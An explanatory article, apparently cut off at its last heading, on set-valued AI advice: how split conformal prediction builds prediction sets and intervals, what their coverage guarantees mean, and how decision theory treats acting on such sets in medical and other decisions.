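# Set-valued AI advice: how sets and intervals differ from single answers in decision support

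## What set-valued advice is and why AI systems give it

In set-valued AI advice, an AI system returns several possible answers to a question, or a numerical range, and a person chooses among them. More familiar AI advice gives a single answer, as when a classifier returns one diagnosis or a pricing model returns one price. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed set-valued advice to express how uncertain a prediction is, and people now use it in fields as different as drug discovery and election forecasting.

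Suppose a doctor uploads a photograph of a rash to a system that distinguishes between psoriasis, eczema and ringworm. The system could return a single answer, either alone ("psoriasis") or with a probability ("psoriasis, 48%"). It could also return a list, "psoriasis or eczema", with a note that such lists contain the right condition in 80% of cases. For a quantity, such as the sale price of a house, the single answer might be "$300,000", and a range, "$280,000 to $320,000", would take the place of the list.

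A point prediction is a single label or number. A prediction set is a list of labels offered as the possible answers to one case, and a prediction interval is a lower and an upper number meant to enclose the true value. Mishra and Schoeffer (2026), in *A Framework for Measuring Appropriate Reliance on Set-Valued AI Advice*, count both sets and intervals as set-valued advice. The same mathematical definition covers both. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, define a set-valued predictor as a rule that maps each input to a subset of the possible outputs, and an interval is a subset of the number line. A prediction interval for the price of one house is usually much wider than a confidence interval for the average price of similar houses, because it is meant to enclose an individual price rather than an average.

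Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer. Size is the number of labels in a set, and width is the distance between the ends of an interval. Coverage and size need to be judged together, because a system can achieve perfect coverage by listing all three conditions every time, which is useless. It can also keep its sets as small as possible by always listing one condition, but then it may be wrong half the time.

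### Outputs close to the definition

A top-k list is a prediction set that contains the model's k most likely labels, with the same k in every case. Its length therefore carries no information, since a top-3 list has three labels whether a rash is easy or hard to diagnose. The designer also cannot fix its coverage in advance, but can only choose k and then measure how often the list contains the correct label. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used the same models to build top-3 lists and sets of varying length, aiming for the same coverage from both. For everyday objects in photographs, the top-3 lists covered 95.0% of test cases, and the varying sets covered 94.1% with an average of only 1.68 labels. For types of names in Wikipedia sentences, the top-3 lists covered 98.3% and the varying sets 98.2%, with an average of 1.82 labels.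 The reduction in length was smallest for emotions in Reddit comments, where the varying sets averaged 2.49 labels and covered 91.8%, compared with 94.4% for the top-3 lists.

Some systems combine a point prediction with set-valued advice by showing a best guess and an interval ("300, range 280 to 320"). Readers can attend to either part, which complicates any experiment that uses this format.

A full probability distribution ("psoriasis 48%, eczema 43%, ringworm 9%") contains more information than a set. Dropping the unlikely labels turns it into a set, but a reader can't recover the probabilities from "psoriasis or eczema". A system that abstains gives the least information. It rules nothing out, so it has in effect returned the set of all answers. Verbal hedges are harder to classify. "Could be psoriasis, could be eczema" works as a set because it names the alternatives, but it has no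 stated coverage. "Probably psoriasis" names one answer, so it is closer to a point prediction with a vague probability attached.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Building a set would be easy if a system had the true probability of every label. In the ideal procedure that Simeone and Romano describe, the system lists the labels from most to least probable and stops once their probabilities add up to the target coverage. A trained model has only estimates of those probabilities, and when the estimates are off, a set whose estimated probabilities add up to 80% may contain the true label far less than 80% of the time.

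Conformal prediction avoids the problem by checking the model against past cases with known answers. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gave the first book-length account in 2005. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain for practitioners in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and hold back n other cases. These are the calibration cases.
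2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y fits the case x badly. For labels, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model gives to y. For numbers, it is often the distance between y and the model's estimate.
3. Compute the score of the true answer in each calibration case, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an error rate α (0.2 for 80% coverage) and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". The k-th smallest score is the threshold q.
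5. For a new case x, return every answer whose score is no larger than the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

For example, nine past patients with confirmed diagnoses might have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Each score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the patient's true condition, so a score of 0.05 means the model gave it 95%, and 0.90 means it gave only 10%. For 80% coverage, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.60. A label enters the set if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.60, which means the model gives it at least 40%.

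Three new patients arrive. For patient A, the model gives psoriasis 0.78, eczema 0.15 and ringworm 0.07. Only psoriasis reaches 0.40, so the doctor sees one label. For patient B, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.43 and 0.09, so the set contains psoriasis and eczema. For patient C, they are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. No label reaches 0.40, so the set is empty.

Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, counts gaps to explain why setting the threshold at the eighth smallest of nine scores gives 80% coverage. Nine sorted scores leave ten gaps into which a tenth can fall: one below the smallest, one above the largest and eight in between. If the new patient resembles the old ones, the score of the new patient's true condition is equally likely to land in any of the ten. Eight of the gaps lie below the eighth smallest score, so the new score is at or below the threshold with probability 8/10, and whenever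 it is, the set contains the true condition. In general, the r-th smallest of n scores gives coverage of r/(n + 1), or slightly more if scores can tie.

The condition behind "resembles the old ones" is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the nine old patients and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from a single population satisfy it. The condition fails if a clinic calibrates on adults and then starts to admit children, or if a pricing model's calibration sales all predate a slump. For independent cases, Simeone and Romano give a lower bound on coverage that falls as the distribution of the new cases moves away from that of the calibration cases. Giving more weight to recent calibration cases can limit the loss of coverage.

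The argument holds regardless of the model's quality, which accounts for much of the method's appeal, so coverage is not evidence of a good model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that when the model fits the data badly, the sets keep their coverage by growing, potentially without limit.

### Empty sets and other scores

Patient C's empty set arises when the model is least certain of the answer, but a doctor might read it as a finding that the patient has none of the three conditions. As one remedy, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung-cancer study with two labels, responder and non-responder, replaced every empty set with both labels, which can only raise coverage.

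A different score avoids this problem. Angelopoulos and Bates describe adaptive prediction sets, in which the score is the sum of the label probabilities from the most likely label down to and including the true one. The set for a new case includes labels in the same order until their total reaches the threshold, and it always includes at least the first. Suppose calibration with this score puts the threshold at 0.90. Patient C's totals are 0.35, 0.68 and 1.00, so the set includes all three conditions, which is a sensible way to show that the photograph doesn't narrow down the diagnosis. Patient B still gets two labels, and Patient A now gets two as well, because 0.78 is below 0.90. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score produces the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy groups too often. The adaptive score reduces that imbalance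 but produces somewhat larger sets.

### The same procedure for a number

The method for intervals is the same except for the score, which is now the size of the model's error. Suppose the model's estimates for nine past house sales missed the price by 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 40 thousand dollars. The target is again 80% and the rank is again 8, so the cutoff is the eighth smallest error, $20,000. If the model estimates a new house at $300,000, the interval includes every price within $20,000 of that, from $280,000 to $320,000.

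This version gives every house an interval of the same width, whether it is a standard terrace or an unusual conversion. A more flexible method, conformalized quantile regression, starts with a model that estimates two prices for each house, one that a tenth of such houses would sell below and one that a tenth would sell above. The calibration step then moves both ends of every interval outwards or inwards by the same amount. Houses that are harder to price get wider intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates think this is often the best way to produce intervals.

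### Coverage against size

Higher coverage costs larger sets. With the same nine patients and nine sales, the target alone decides how much the advice rules out:

| Target coverage | Threshold | Labels need at least | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | House price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7th of 9 | 0.55 | psoriasis | empty | empty | 285 to 315 |
| 80% | 8th of 9 | 0.40 | psoriasis | psoriasis, eczema | empty | 280 to 320 |
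| 90% | 9th of 9 | 0.10 | psoriasis, eczema | psoriasis, eczema | all three | 260 to 340 |
| 95% | none exists | no minimum | all three | all three | all three | any price |

Raising the coverage level from 80% to 90% doubles the width of the price interval, because the prediction for one sale in the calibration data was off by 40. At 95%, the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist. No finite threshold can guarantee that coverage, so the interval must include every possible price.

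*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* set its coverage target at 80% because a target of 90 or 95% would have left many more patients with both possible labels, which gives no information about how a patient will respond. Set size also depends on the quality of the model, since a weaker model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. *MRC-Net*, a system that classifies plant diseases, used a 90% target on three collections of images. On two of them, the sets averaged close to one label. On the third, which contained photographs taken in natural scenes, the model's top label was right only 38.9% of the time. The sets still covered 90.8% of cases, but they averaged 2.68 labels.

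Besides being too large, a set can include unlikely labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts gave the same images. The conformal sets reliably included the true class, but they often included unlikely ones too. A coverage guarantee doesn't limit which other classes the set includes, so a doctor may spend time on a possibility that no colleague would have raised.

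### Why 80% coverage is not 80% for this patient

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all the cases the system will meet. "80% coverage" next to a set therefore doesn't mean that a given patient has one of the listed conditions with probability 80%. In the worked example, Patient C's set is empty, so it cannot contain the true condition. The average across patients is still 80% because other patients' sets have higher coverage.

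Sets can also reach their promised average coverage while failing a particular group, which is harder to notice. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, overall coverage is still exactly 90%. The constant-width price interval can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose 80% of houses are ordinary, and their prices fall inside the interval 95% of the time, while the other 20% are unusual, and their prices fall inside only 20% of the time. Average coverage is the promised 80%, but the interval for an unusual house is probably wrong.

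A user would like conditional coverage, meaning 80% coverage for every individual input. Simeone and Romano note that no method can guarantee this without strong assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs. A designer can make coverage more even by calibrating separately for each group of patients, which requires enough calibration cases in each group, or by using a score that adapts to difficulty, as adaptive sets and quantile regression do. Neither approach guarantees 80% coverage for a particular person.

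Published work also blurs this distinction. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, but then says the method provides an uncertainty bound for each individual that is "useful for personalised healthcare". Each individual does get a set, but the coverage figure does not apply to that particular set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, specifically identify "personalized" as this kind of misreading.

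The 80% in the worked example is also an average over all the groups of nine past patients that the clinic might have collected, whereas a real clinic collects one group and then uses the resulting threshold for months. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of coverage for a single calibration set. Applied to nine scores and an 80% target, it implies that about one clinic in five would end up with true coverage below 70%, so nine scores are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few for a hospital. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in images of colon tissue. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, 19% of calibrations covered less than 85% of new cases, and shortfalls of that size disappeared only with 200 calibration cases. For a 90% target,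 Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88 and 92%.

Software can also reduce coverage. Lalakiya audited ten released packages for conformal prediction and found that all seven implementations for tabular data used the correct rank, while some forecasting tools did not. The worst case came from using too few calibration scores. A 90% target needs at least nine scores and a 95% target at least 19, but the forecasting package statsforecast uses two by default. With a 90% target, its intervals looked ordinary but covered 58.4% of cases on one archive of forecasting data. Lalakiya tested 14 ways of calling these packages with too few scores, and five returned a finite number without any warning. Stated coverage should therefore be checked on fresh cases, even when the theorem behind it is sound.

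### Why answer with a set at all

The most direct reason to give a set is that a single answer doesn't show how uncertain the model is. "Psoriasis" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.35. Cresswell and colleagues observe that standard classifiers often return one answer with no measure of uncertainty. They credit prediction sets with signaling the model's uncertainty through their size and supplying alternatives through their contents.

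A model's raw probabilities are often wrong, which limits what seems a simpler solution to the first of these, showing the probability next to the label. A calibrated probability matches how often the event happens, so of all the cases in which the system states 48% for psoriasis, 48% turn out to be psoriasis. Neural networks do not produce calibrated probabilities by default. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) describes standard networks as typically overconfident, with an accuracy below their stated confidence. Language models have the same problem, and *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Ashby, Nguyen and Luo) describes it as particularly marked after the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences.

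Designers can correct a model's probabilities with the same kind of held-back data that conformal prediction uses. A standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing their order. Miscalibration alone is therefore not a reason to prefer sets, since trustworthy sets and trustworthy probabilities both require a calibration step.

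The case for sets gets stronger as the number of labels grows. Hullman and colleagues argue that calibrating probabilities over many labels takes too much data. If probabilities come in steps of ten percentage points, three labels allow 66 different distributions, and 20 labels allow about 20 million. To check directly that each distribution is calibrated, a designer would need past cases for every one. Split conformal prediction estimates only one number, the threshold, however many labels there are. This comparison is a little unfair because a system that shows only the top label and its probability needs calibration only for that probability, which takes far less data. In exchange for needing less data, split conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average.

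A short list is also most obviously practical when a task has very many labels. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* explored sets of cause-of-death codes for human coders to refine. At a 90% target, the number of codes varies between certificates, and the coder starts from a shortlist instead of the whole classification.

Another argument for sets draws on ordinary conversation. People who are unsure tend to say so and offer alternatives, as in "it's either Tuesday or Wednesday", and Cresswell and colleagues present conformal sets as a way for a model to do the same. The analogy makes sets seem natural, but it is weak evidence that they help, because a friend chooses the alternatives with some idea of what the listener needs, while a conformal set includes every answer that passes a threshold.

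None of these reasons shows that a person decides better with a set. Hullman and colleagues call the value of conformal sets for human decisions "elusive", because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what decision-makers want and how they choose. A set also leaves out information that a good probability would provide. Patient B's doctor learns that psoriasis and eczema are both possible but not which is more likely. How a rational person should decide in that position is a question for decision theory.

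### How widespread the practice is

Mishra and Schoeffer write that set-valued advice "is increasingly being used", but give no count. Counts do exist for research papers. Ashby and colleagues searched for studies that apply conformal prediction to language models and found none from before 2023 but 106 by early 2026. The number of publications doubled between 2024 and 2025. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) found fewer papers that use conformal methods to predict what a treatment will do for a patient. They all date from 2021 to 2025, with more in the later years, and the review still describes their number as relatively small.

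In *Preface*, the introduction to a journal issue on conformal prediction, Carlsson, Cherubin and Nguyen (2026) call the method the emerging "de facto standard tool" for mathematical guarantees on the performance of learning systems. They work in the field, so this is an insiders' view. The ten packages in Lalakiya's audit are more neutral evidence of the method's standing, since anyone who wants conformal intervals can install them.

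Evidence of use outside research is thinner and consists mostly of examples. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues list several in *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'*. The drug company AstraZeneca uses conformal methods to reduce how many compounds it must test in the laboratory, Microsoft's Azure cloud service uses them to detect anomalies, and the Washington Post has used them to forecast ranges of likely results in US elections. Only the newspaper's ranges are clearly set-valued output meant for people to read, since conformal methods can help choose compounds or flag anomalies without anyone seeing a set. These examples show that organisations trust the method, but not that doctors, buyers or caseworkers now routinely receive sets instead of single answers.

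Research on how people respond to AI advice has also focused on single answers. Studies of reliance on AI surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict one discrete label, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

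## Theory: what a set tells a decision-maker

A doctor who reads "psoriasis or eczema" still has to prescribe a cream, order a test or send the patient home. How much the list helps depends on which options are available and how harmful each mistake would be. Decision theory quantifies both, and Hullman and colleagues use it to compare prediction sets with probabilities.

### The decision problem

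Their framework has four parts. The state is the relevant fact that the person cannot see, such as whether a mole is benign or a melanoma. The actions are the available options. The loss is a number for how bad each action is in each state. The signal is what the person sees before acting, such as a photograph, a model's output or both.

Suppose a doctor can either discharge a patient with a suspicious mole or order a biopsy. Discharge carries a loss of 100 if the patient has melanoma and 0 if not, while a biopsy carries a loss of 3 either way. If melanoma has probability p, the expected loss is 100p for discharge and 3 for a biopsy. These are equal at p = 3%, so a doctor who wants the lowest expected loss discharges patients below 3% and orders a biopsy above it.

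Hullman and colleagues object to scoring decisions by how often the final answer matched the truth, because such a score penalises sensible decisions that happened to turn out badly. When the probability of melanoma is 10%, for example, a doctor is right to order a biopsy, even though nine out of ten such biopsies find nothing. The score also counts a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equal mistakes.

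One can measure the value of advice by comparing two ideal decision-makers who both know how common each state is. The first sees the signal and knows how often each signal accompanies each state, and so can update by Bayes' rule and pick the best action for every signal. The second sees no signal and has to choose one action for all cases. If R is the expected loss with the signal and R₀ the expected loss without it, the value of the information is R₀ − R.

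Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 1% risk of melanoma and half have a 10% risk, for an overall risk of 5.5%. Without advice, the doctor does best to biopsy everyone, at a loss of 3 per patient, because discharging everyone has an expected loss of 5.5 per patient. If a system shows each patient's risk, the doctor can discharge the first half at an expected loss of 1 and biopsy the second half at a loss of 3. The average loss is then 2, so showing the risks reduces the expected loss by 1 per patient.

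A system that returns only its most likely label would return "benign" for every patient in this clinic. A signal that never varies is worth 0, and a doctor who believes the label discharges everyone and loses 5.5 per patient, which is worse than having no system. Returning the set {benign, melanoma} for every patient is also worth 0, but a doctor who responds to it with a biopsy loses only 3 per patient.

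A set can be worth as much as the probability. If the system returns {benign} for the low-risk half and {benign, melanoma} for the high-risk half, both are worth 1. The set's value depends on the cutoff at which melanoma enters it. A cutoff of 3% separates exactly the patients this doctor should biopsy from the rest. For a mole on the eyelid, where the loss from a biopsy might be 8, the cutoff would have to be 8%. A doctor who sees the probability can apply either cutoff without changing the system.

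### Why a calibrated probability is enough

We assume for now that the doctor knows nothing about the patients beyond what the model knows. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 1% probability of melanoma, about one of them has it. Discharging all 100 therefore leads to a total loss of about 100, while biopsying them all leads to a loss of 300. The doctor cannot tell these patients apart, so no rule that uses only the forecast can beat discharging them all. The same reasoning applies to patients at 10% and to every other forecast.

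Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the general proof for a risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the expected loss. The expected loss is an average over everything the person might observe, so the person can minimise it separately for each observation. The person supplies the losses and needs the observation only for the probability it implies for each state.

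A calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Simeone's example is a forecaster who ignores the details of each case and always states the base rate, which is 5.5% in the clinic above. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no value to the doctor, who would have biopsied every patient without it.

A set does not tell a risk-neutral doctor which action to take. The set {benign, melanoma} is accurate both for a patient with a 1% risk of melanoma, whom the doctor should discharge, and for a patient with a 10% risk, whom the doctor should biopsy. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way for a risk-neutral person to act on a set, even when the person has no information of their own.

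### When the doctor knows more than the model

That assumption often fails because doctors notice things that the model does not, which is partly why hospitals keep them in charge. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 10% probability of melanoma, and ten of them have it. The doctor also examines the mole and asks whether it has changed. The examination is reassuring for 50 patients, one of whom has melanoma. Nine of the other 50 have it.

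A doctor who follows the model's probability biopsies all 100, at a cost of 300. A doctor who also uses the examination discharges the 50 reassuring cases, where the rate is 2%, and biopsies the rest. The one expected missed case costs 100 and the biopsies cost 150, for a total of 250. The model's 10% is calibrated for the whole group but wrong for each half. For Hullman and colleagues, the ideal signal here would be a probability calibrated given both the model's forecast and the doctor's own.

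The doctor cannot compute that probability from the two forecasts alone. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies people who receive several calibrated forecasts and finds that the same forecasts can be consistent with many combined probabilities. Suppose the base rate is 5.5% and the model and the doctor each estimate 10%. If both estimates are based on the same irregular border, the combined probability is still 10%. If they are based on separate clues that are independent given the diagnosis, it is about 17.5%.

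Sets have the same difficulty. Coverage is based only on the information given to the model, so a 99% figure may not hold among patients who mention that the mole has doubled in size since spring. A set also gives the doctor less information, because it does not show how strong the model's evidence was before the examination.

### Ways of using a set

Since theory prescribes no single procedure, Hullman and colleagues formalise several that people might follow. Their example has three states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A decision-maker then sees the set {B, C} from a system with 95% coverage.

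Someone who knows exactly how the features of a case relate to its outcome gains nothing from the set, because the system computed it from those same features. A set can therefore only help someone who knows less.

A more modest Bayesian model assumes that the decision-maker knows how often each set appears in each state. Suppose {B, C} appears in 4% of A cases, 24% of B cases and 60% of C cases. Multiplying these rates by the priors gives 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10, so the updated probabilities are 10%, 40% and 50%. The calculation does not use the stated coverage. C moves from least likely to most likely because {B, C} appears much more often in C cases than in the others.

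Few people have such a record. Someone who uses the set to check a prior guess might give 95% of their belief to the labels inside it and 5% to those outside, keeping the prior proportions within each group. If the set is {B, C}, B gets two-thirds of the 95% and C gets one-third, because B was twice as likely as C. This would be reasonable if the system always returned either {A} or {B, C}, but real sets overlap, and the choice of one set over another can be evidence. The calculation also applies average coverage to a single case. In a variant, the person treats labels similar to those in the set as if they were in it, so if A resembles B, the person considers all three again.

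Another possibility is to suppress the uncertainty and treat every label in the set as equally likely and everything outside it as impossible. The different procedures lead to quite different beliefs:

| How the person uses {B, C} | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, prior only | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Bayesian updating on the record above | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Checking a prior guess at 95% coverage | 5% | 63% | 32% |
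| Equal belief over the set | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A set can also save attention. Hullman and colleagues borrow the idea of rational inattention from economics, in which a person weighs the benefit of more information against the mental effort of acquiring it. That effort depends on how much uncertainty the person has to remove. Identifying one label among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of information, and a set that narrows the options to eight reduces this to 3. The person can use the saved effort to tell the eight apart. A set saves almost no effort when the only possible labels are "benign" and "melanoma".

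The two Bayesians can never do worse on average than someone with no advice, but the others can. For example, if every mole in a clinic has a 1% risk of melanoma and the system always lists both labels, a doctor who knows the base rate and ignores the system discharges everyone, at an expected loss of 1. A doctor who treats the labels in the set as equally likely thinks each patient has a 50% chance of melanoma and biopsies them all, at a loss of 3.

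### The max-min rule

The remaining procedure, the max-min rule, does not involve beliefs. A person finds the worst loss each action could cause across the labels in the set, then takes the action whose worst loss is smallest. With {benign, melanoma}, the worst loss is 100 for discharge and 3 for a biopsy, so the doctor orders the biopsy. With {benign}, the worst loss is 0 for discharge and 3 for a biopsy, so the doctor discharges the patient.

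The rule depends on some mistakes being worse than others. In the example with {B, C}, if the task is only to name the state and every wrong name is equally bad, then naming B and naming C have the same worst loss, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that the rule is right for a risk-averse person who wants a guarantee that holds with high probability, rather than a good average outcome. This goal is called value at risk. For losses, an action's value at risk is the smallest bound that the loss stays within with probability at least 1 − α. A policy's certificate gives a bound for each case, and the bounds must hold in at least a share 1 − α of cases overall. The person wants these bounds to be as good as possible on average.

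Their first result is that the max-min rule is optimal for this person under the following conditions:

- The error rate α is below 0.5.
- The sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α.
- The person has no other information about the labels.
- The person judges each policy by how it performs under the least favourable distribution that is consistent with the coverage guarantee.

Simeone's lecture notes briefly explain why coverage produces a certificate. Whenever the set contains the true state, the loss cannot exceed the worst loss over the states in the set. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, so the loss stays within that bound with at least the same probability. *Certified Decisions* (2025) similarly concludes that the worst loss over a statistical confidence set certifies any decision, and that for any reasonable certified decision made another way, some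 confidence set leads to one at least as good.

The second, more surprising result of Kiyani and colleagues is that a well-designed set discards no information that a risk-averse person could use. To prove this, they start with the best possible policy and its certificates and, for each case, collect all the labels for which the chosen action meets its certificate. These sets have the required coverage, and applying the max-min rule to them does as well as the original policy.

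This holds for sets designed around one person's losses, ideally with knowledge of the true probabilities, but not for standard conformal sets, which are built without considering losses. Kiyani and colleagues also show that the best sets need not come from applying a cutoff to a score, which is how split conformal prediction works. They therefore propose Risk-Averse Calibration, which keeps the usual coverage guarantee and uses the model's estimated probabilities to tailor the sets to the decision.

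### How cautious is a risk-averse doctor?

A risk-averse doctor who minimizes value at risk is not always more cautious than a risk-neutral one. With α = 5% and a 4% chance of melanoma, discharge leads to no loss with probability 96%, so its value at risk is 0. The value at risk of a biopsy is 3, so the risk-averse doctor discharges the patient. The risk-neutral doctor orders the biopsy because its expected loss is 3, compared with 4 for discharge. With α = 1% and a 2% chance of melanoma, the risk-averse doctor orders the biopsy and the risk-neutral doctor discharges the patient.

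The underlying problem, according to Simeone, is that value at risk limits how often failures occur but ignores how severe they are. He suggests adding conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst α share of cases. For the patient with a 4% chance of melanoma, the worst 5% of outcomes is four parts melanoma and one part benign, so the average loss is 80 for discharge and 3 for a biopsy.

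Kiyani and colleagues tested their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, on chest X-rays with four possible conditions, for which the system had to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility under a calibrated model gave the best average result, but this approach chose no action for more than 60% of patients who had COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced that to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations with α = 0.05, it cut recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2 by 75% and lowered average utility by 15%.

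Much of the X-ray result's apparent support for sets comes from the table of utilities. For a healthy patient, no action scores 10 and further testing scores 4. For a COVID-19 patient, they score 0 and 8. If these are the only two possibilities, no action has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 passes 43%. A hospital that regards a missed infection as a disaster should give it a far worse score, and testing would then have the higher expected utility at much lower probabilities. The experiment shows that the max-min rule can protect against some mistakes whose harm the utilities understate, but not that minimising expected loss is reckless when the losses are right.

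### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores every label outside the set, however harmful it would be to miss. A doctor following the rule who sees {benign} discharges the patient whether coverage is 99% or 60%. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) correct this by returning to expected loss. They consider the highest expected loss each action could have, assuming only that the true label lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

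The least favourable distribution puts as much probability as it can on the worst label outside the set, which is α, and the rest on the worst label inside. An action therefore scores

(1 − α) × worst loss inside the set + α × worst loss outside the set

whenever the loss outside is the larger of the two. Otherwise the score is simply the worst loss inside. The person takes the action with the lowest score. With α = 0, this is the max-min rule.

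For {benign} at 95% coverage, discharge scores 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 and a biopsy scores 3, so the doctor orders a biopsy. At 99% coverage, discharge scores 1, so the doctor discharges the patient. The decision switches at 97% coverage, where the permitted 3% miss rate equals the threshold from the original decision problem. For {benign, melanoma}, no label is left outside the set, so the rule reduces to the worst loss inside it, as before.

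| What the doctor sees | Lowest expected loss | Max-min rule | Wang and Dobriban's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "benign", no coverage stated | depends on the unstated probability | discharge, if read as {benign} | needs a coverage figure |
| {benign, melanoma}, melanoma at 1% | discharge (1 against 3) | biopsy | biopsy |
| {benign, melanoma}, melanoma at 10% | biopsy (3 against 10) | biopsy | biopsy |
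| {benign} at 95% coverage | discharge only if melanoma is below 3% | discharge | biopsy (3 against 5) |
| {benign} at 99% coverage | discharge only if melanoma is below 3% | discharge | discharge (1 against 3) |

The new rule corrects max-min when it allows too much risk. But a patient with a 1% risk of disease and both labels in the set gets an unnecessary biopsy under either rule.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment to see when the difference matters. With the original losses, their full method and Risk-Averse Calibration had similar worst-case losses, but their method made fewer critical mistakes and had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses for severe errors by ten, the average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as α grew, while their method remained stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Choosing by expected loss under a calibrated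 model still did about as well as their method on average loss. A simplified driving task gave similar results, and max-min started to deteriorate there at an α of about 0.03.

Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that the derivation of the rule assumes coverage holds for each case, which conformal prediction does not guarantee. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 receive {benign}, and ten of these have melanoma. The other 800 receive both labels. The sets contain the truth for 990 patients, so coverage is 99%, and the rule gives discharge a score of 1. But a patient with {benign} has a 5% chance of melanoma, so the expected loss of discharge is 5, and the doctor should order a biopsy instead.

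### Guarantees for each action

In that clinic, all the failures are among the 200 discharged patients. The 800 who have a biopsy are safe whatever their diagnosis, so including them in the average hides the risk of discharge. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. The certificate must hold with probability at least 1 − α among the patients the doctor discharges, and also among those the doctor biopsies. At 99%, at most two of the 200 discharged patients could have melanoma.

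This is close to what the melanoma decision requires. A 97% guarantee for discharge limits the rate of melanoma among discharged patients to 3%, so the expected loss from discharging them is no higher than from biopsying them. A 95% guarantee is too weak because it allows an expected loss of up to 5.

The stronger guarantee is harder to provide because changing the sets changes which patients the doctor discharges, and so changes the group in which coverage has to hold. As a result, Zhu and colleagues can prove only half of the earlier equivalence. Sets with the right coverage for each action lead to a policy that is safe for each action, but the best such policy may not correspond to any collection of sets. They describe a specialised action that works very well on a few easy cases and badly elsewhere. A policy not built from sets could reserve it for those cases, while the set-based method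 may choose a safe default near the boundary. Their algorithm handles a finite list of actions. In tests on two real datasets, it reduced coverage failures within each action and kept utility competitive.

### Outcomes that depend on the action

Many decisions affect the outcome being predicted. A biopsy does not change whether a mole is malignant, but a doctor's choice between surgery and a drug can change how the patient will be in a year. A single set of outcomes makes little sense for such a choice. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives the decision-maker one set of plausible outcomes for each action, such as one for surgery and one for the drug. The person then picks the action whose set has the best worst-case outcome.

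Requiring each treatment's sets to contain the outcome 95% of the time does not guarantee 95% coverage for the treatment the rule chooses. Suppose the surgery sets are too optimistic for 5% of patients and the drug sets are too optimistic for a different 5%. An overly optimistic set has a better worst case than it should, so the rule tends to select that treatment. If it does so every time, the chosen treatment's set is wrong for 10% of patients. With more treatments, the error rate could be higher.

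Zheng and Jin instead require coverage for the action the rule selects, which they call policy-coupled coverage. Under this condition, the max-min rule is again optimal for a risk-averse person who faces the least favourable distribution, and using well-designed sets is again no worse than choosing the policy directly. Their method achieved higher utility than existing approaches in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, while maintaining coverage.

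### When probabilities cannot be trusted

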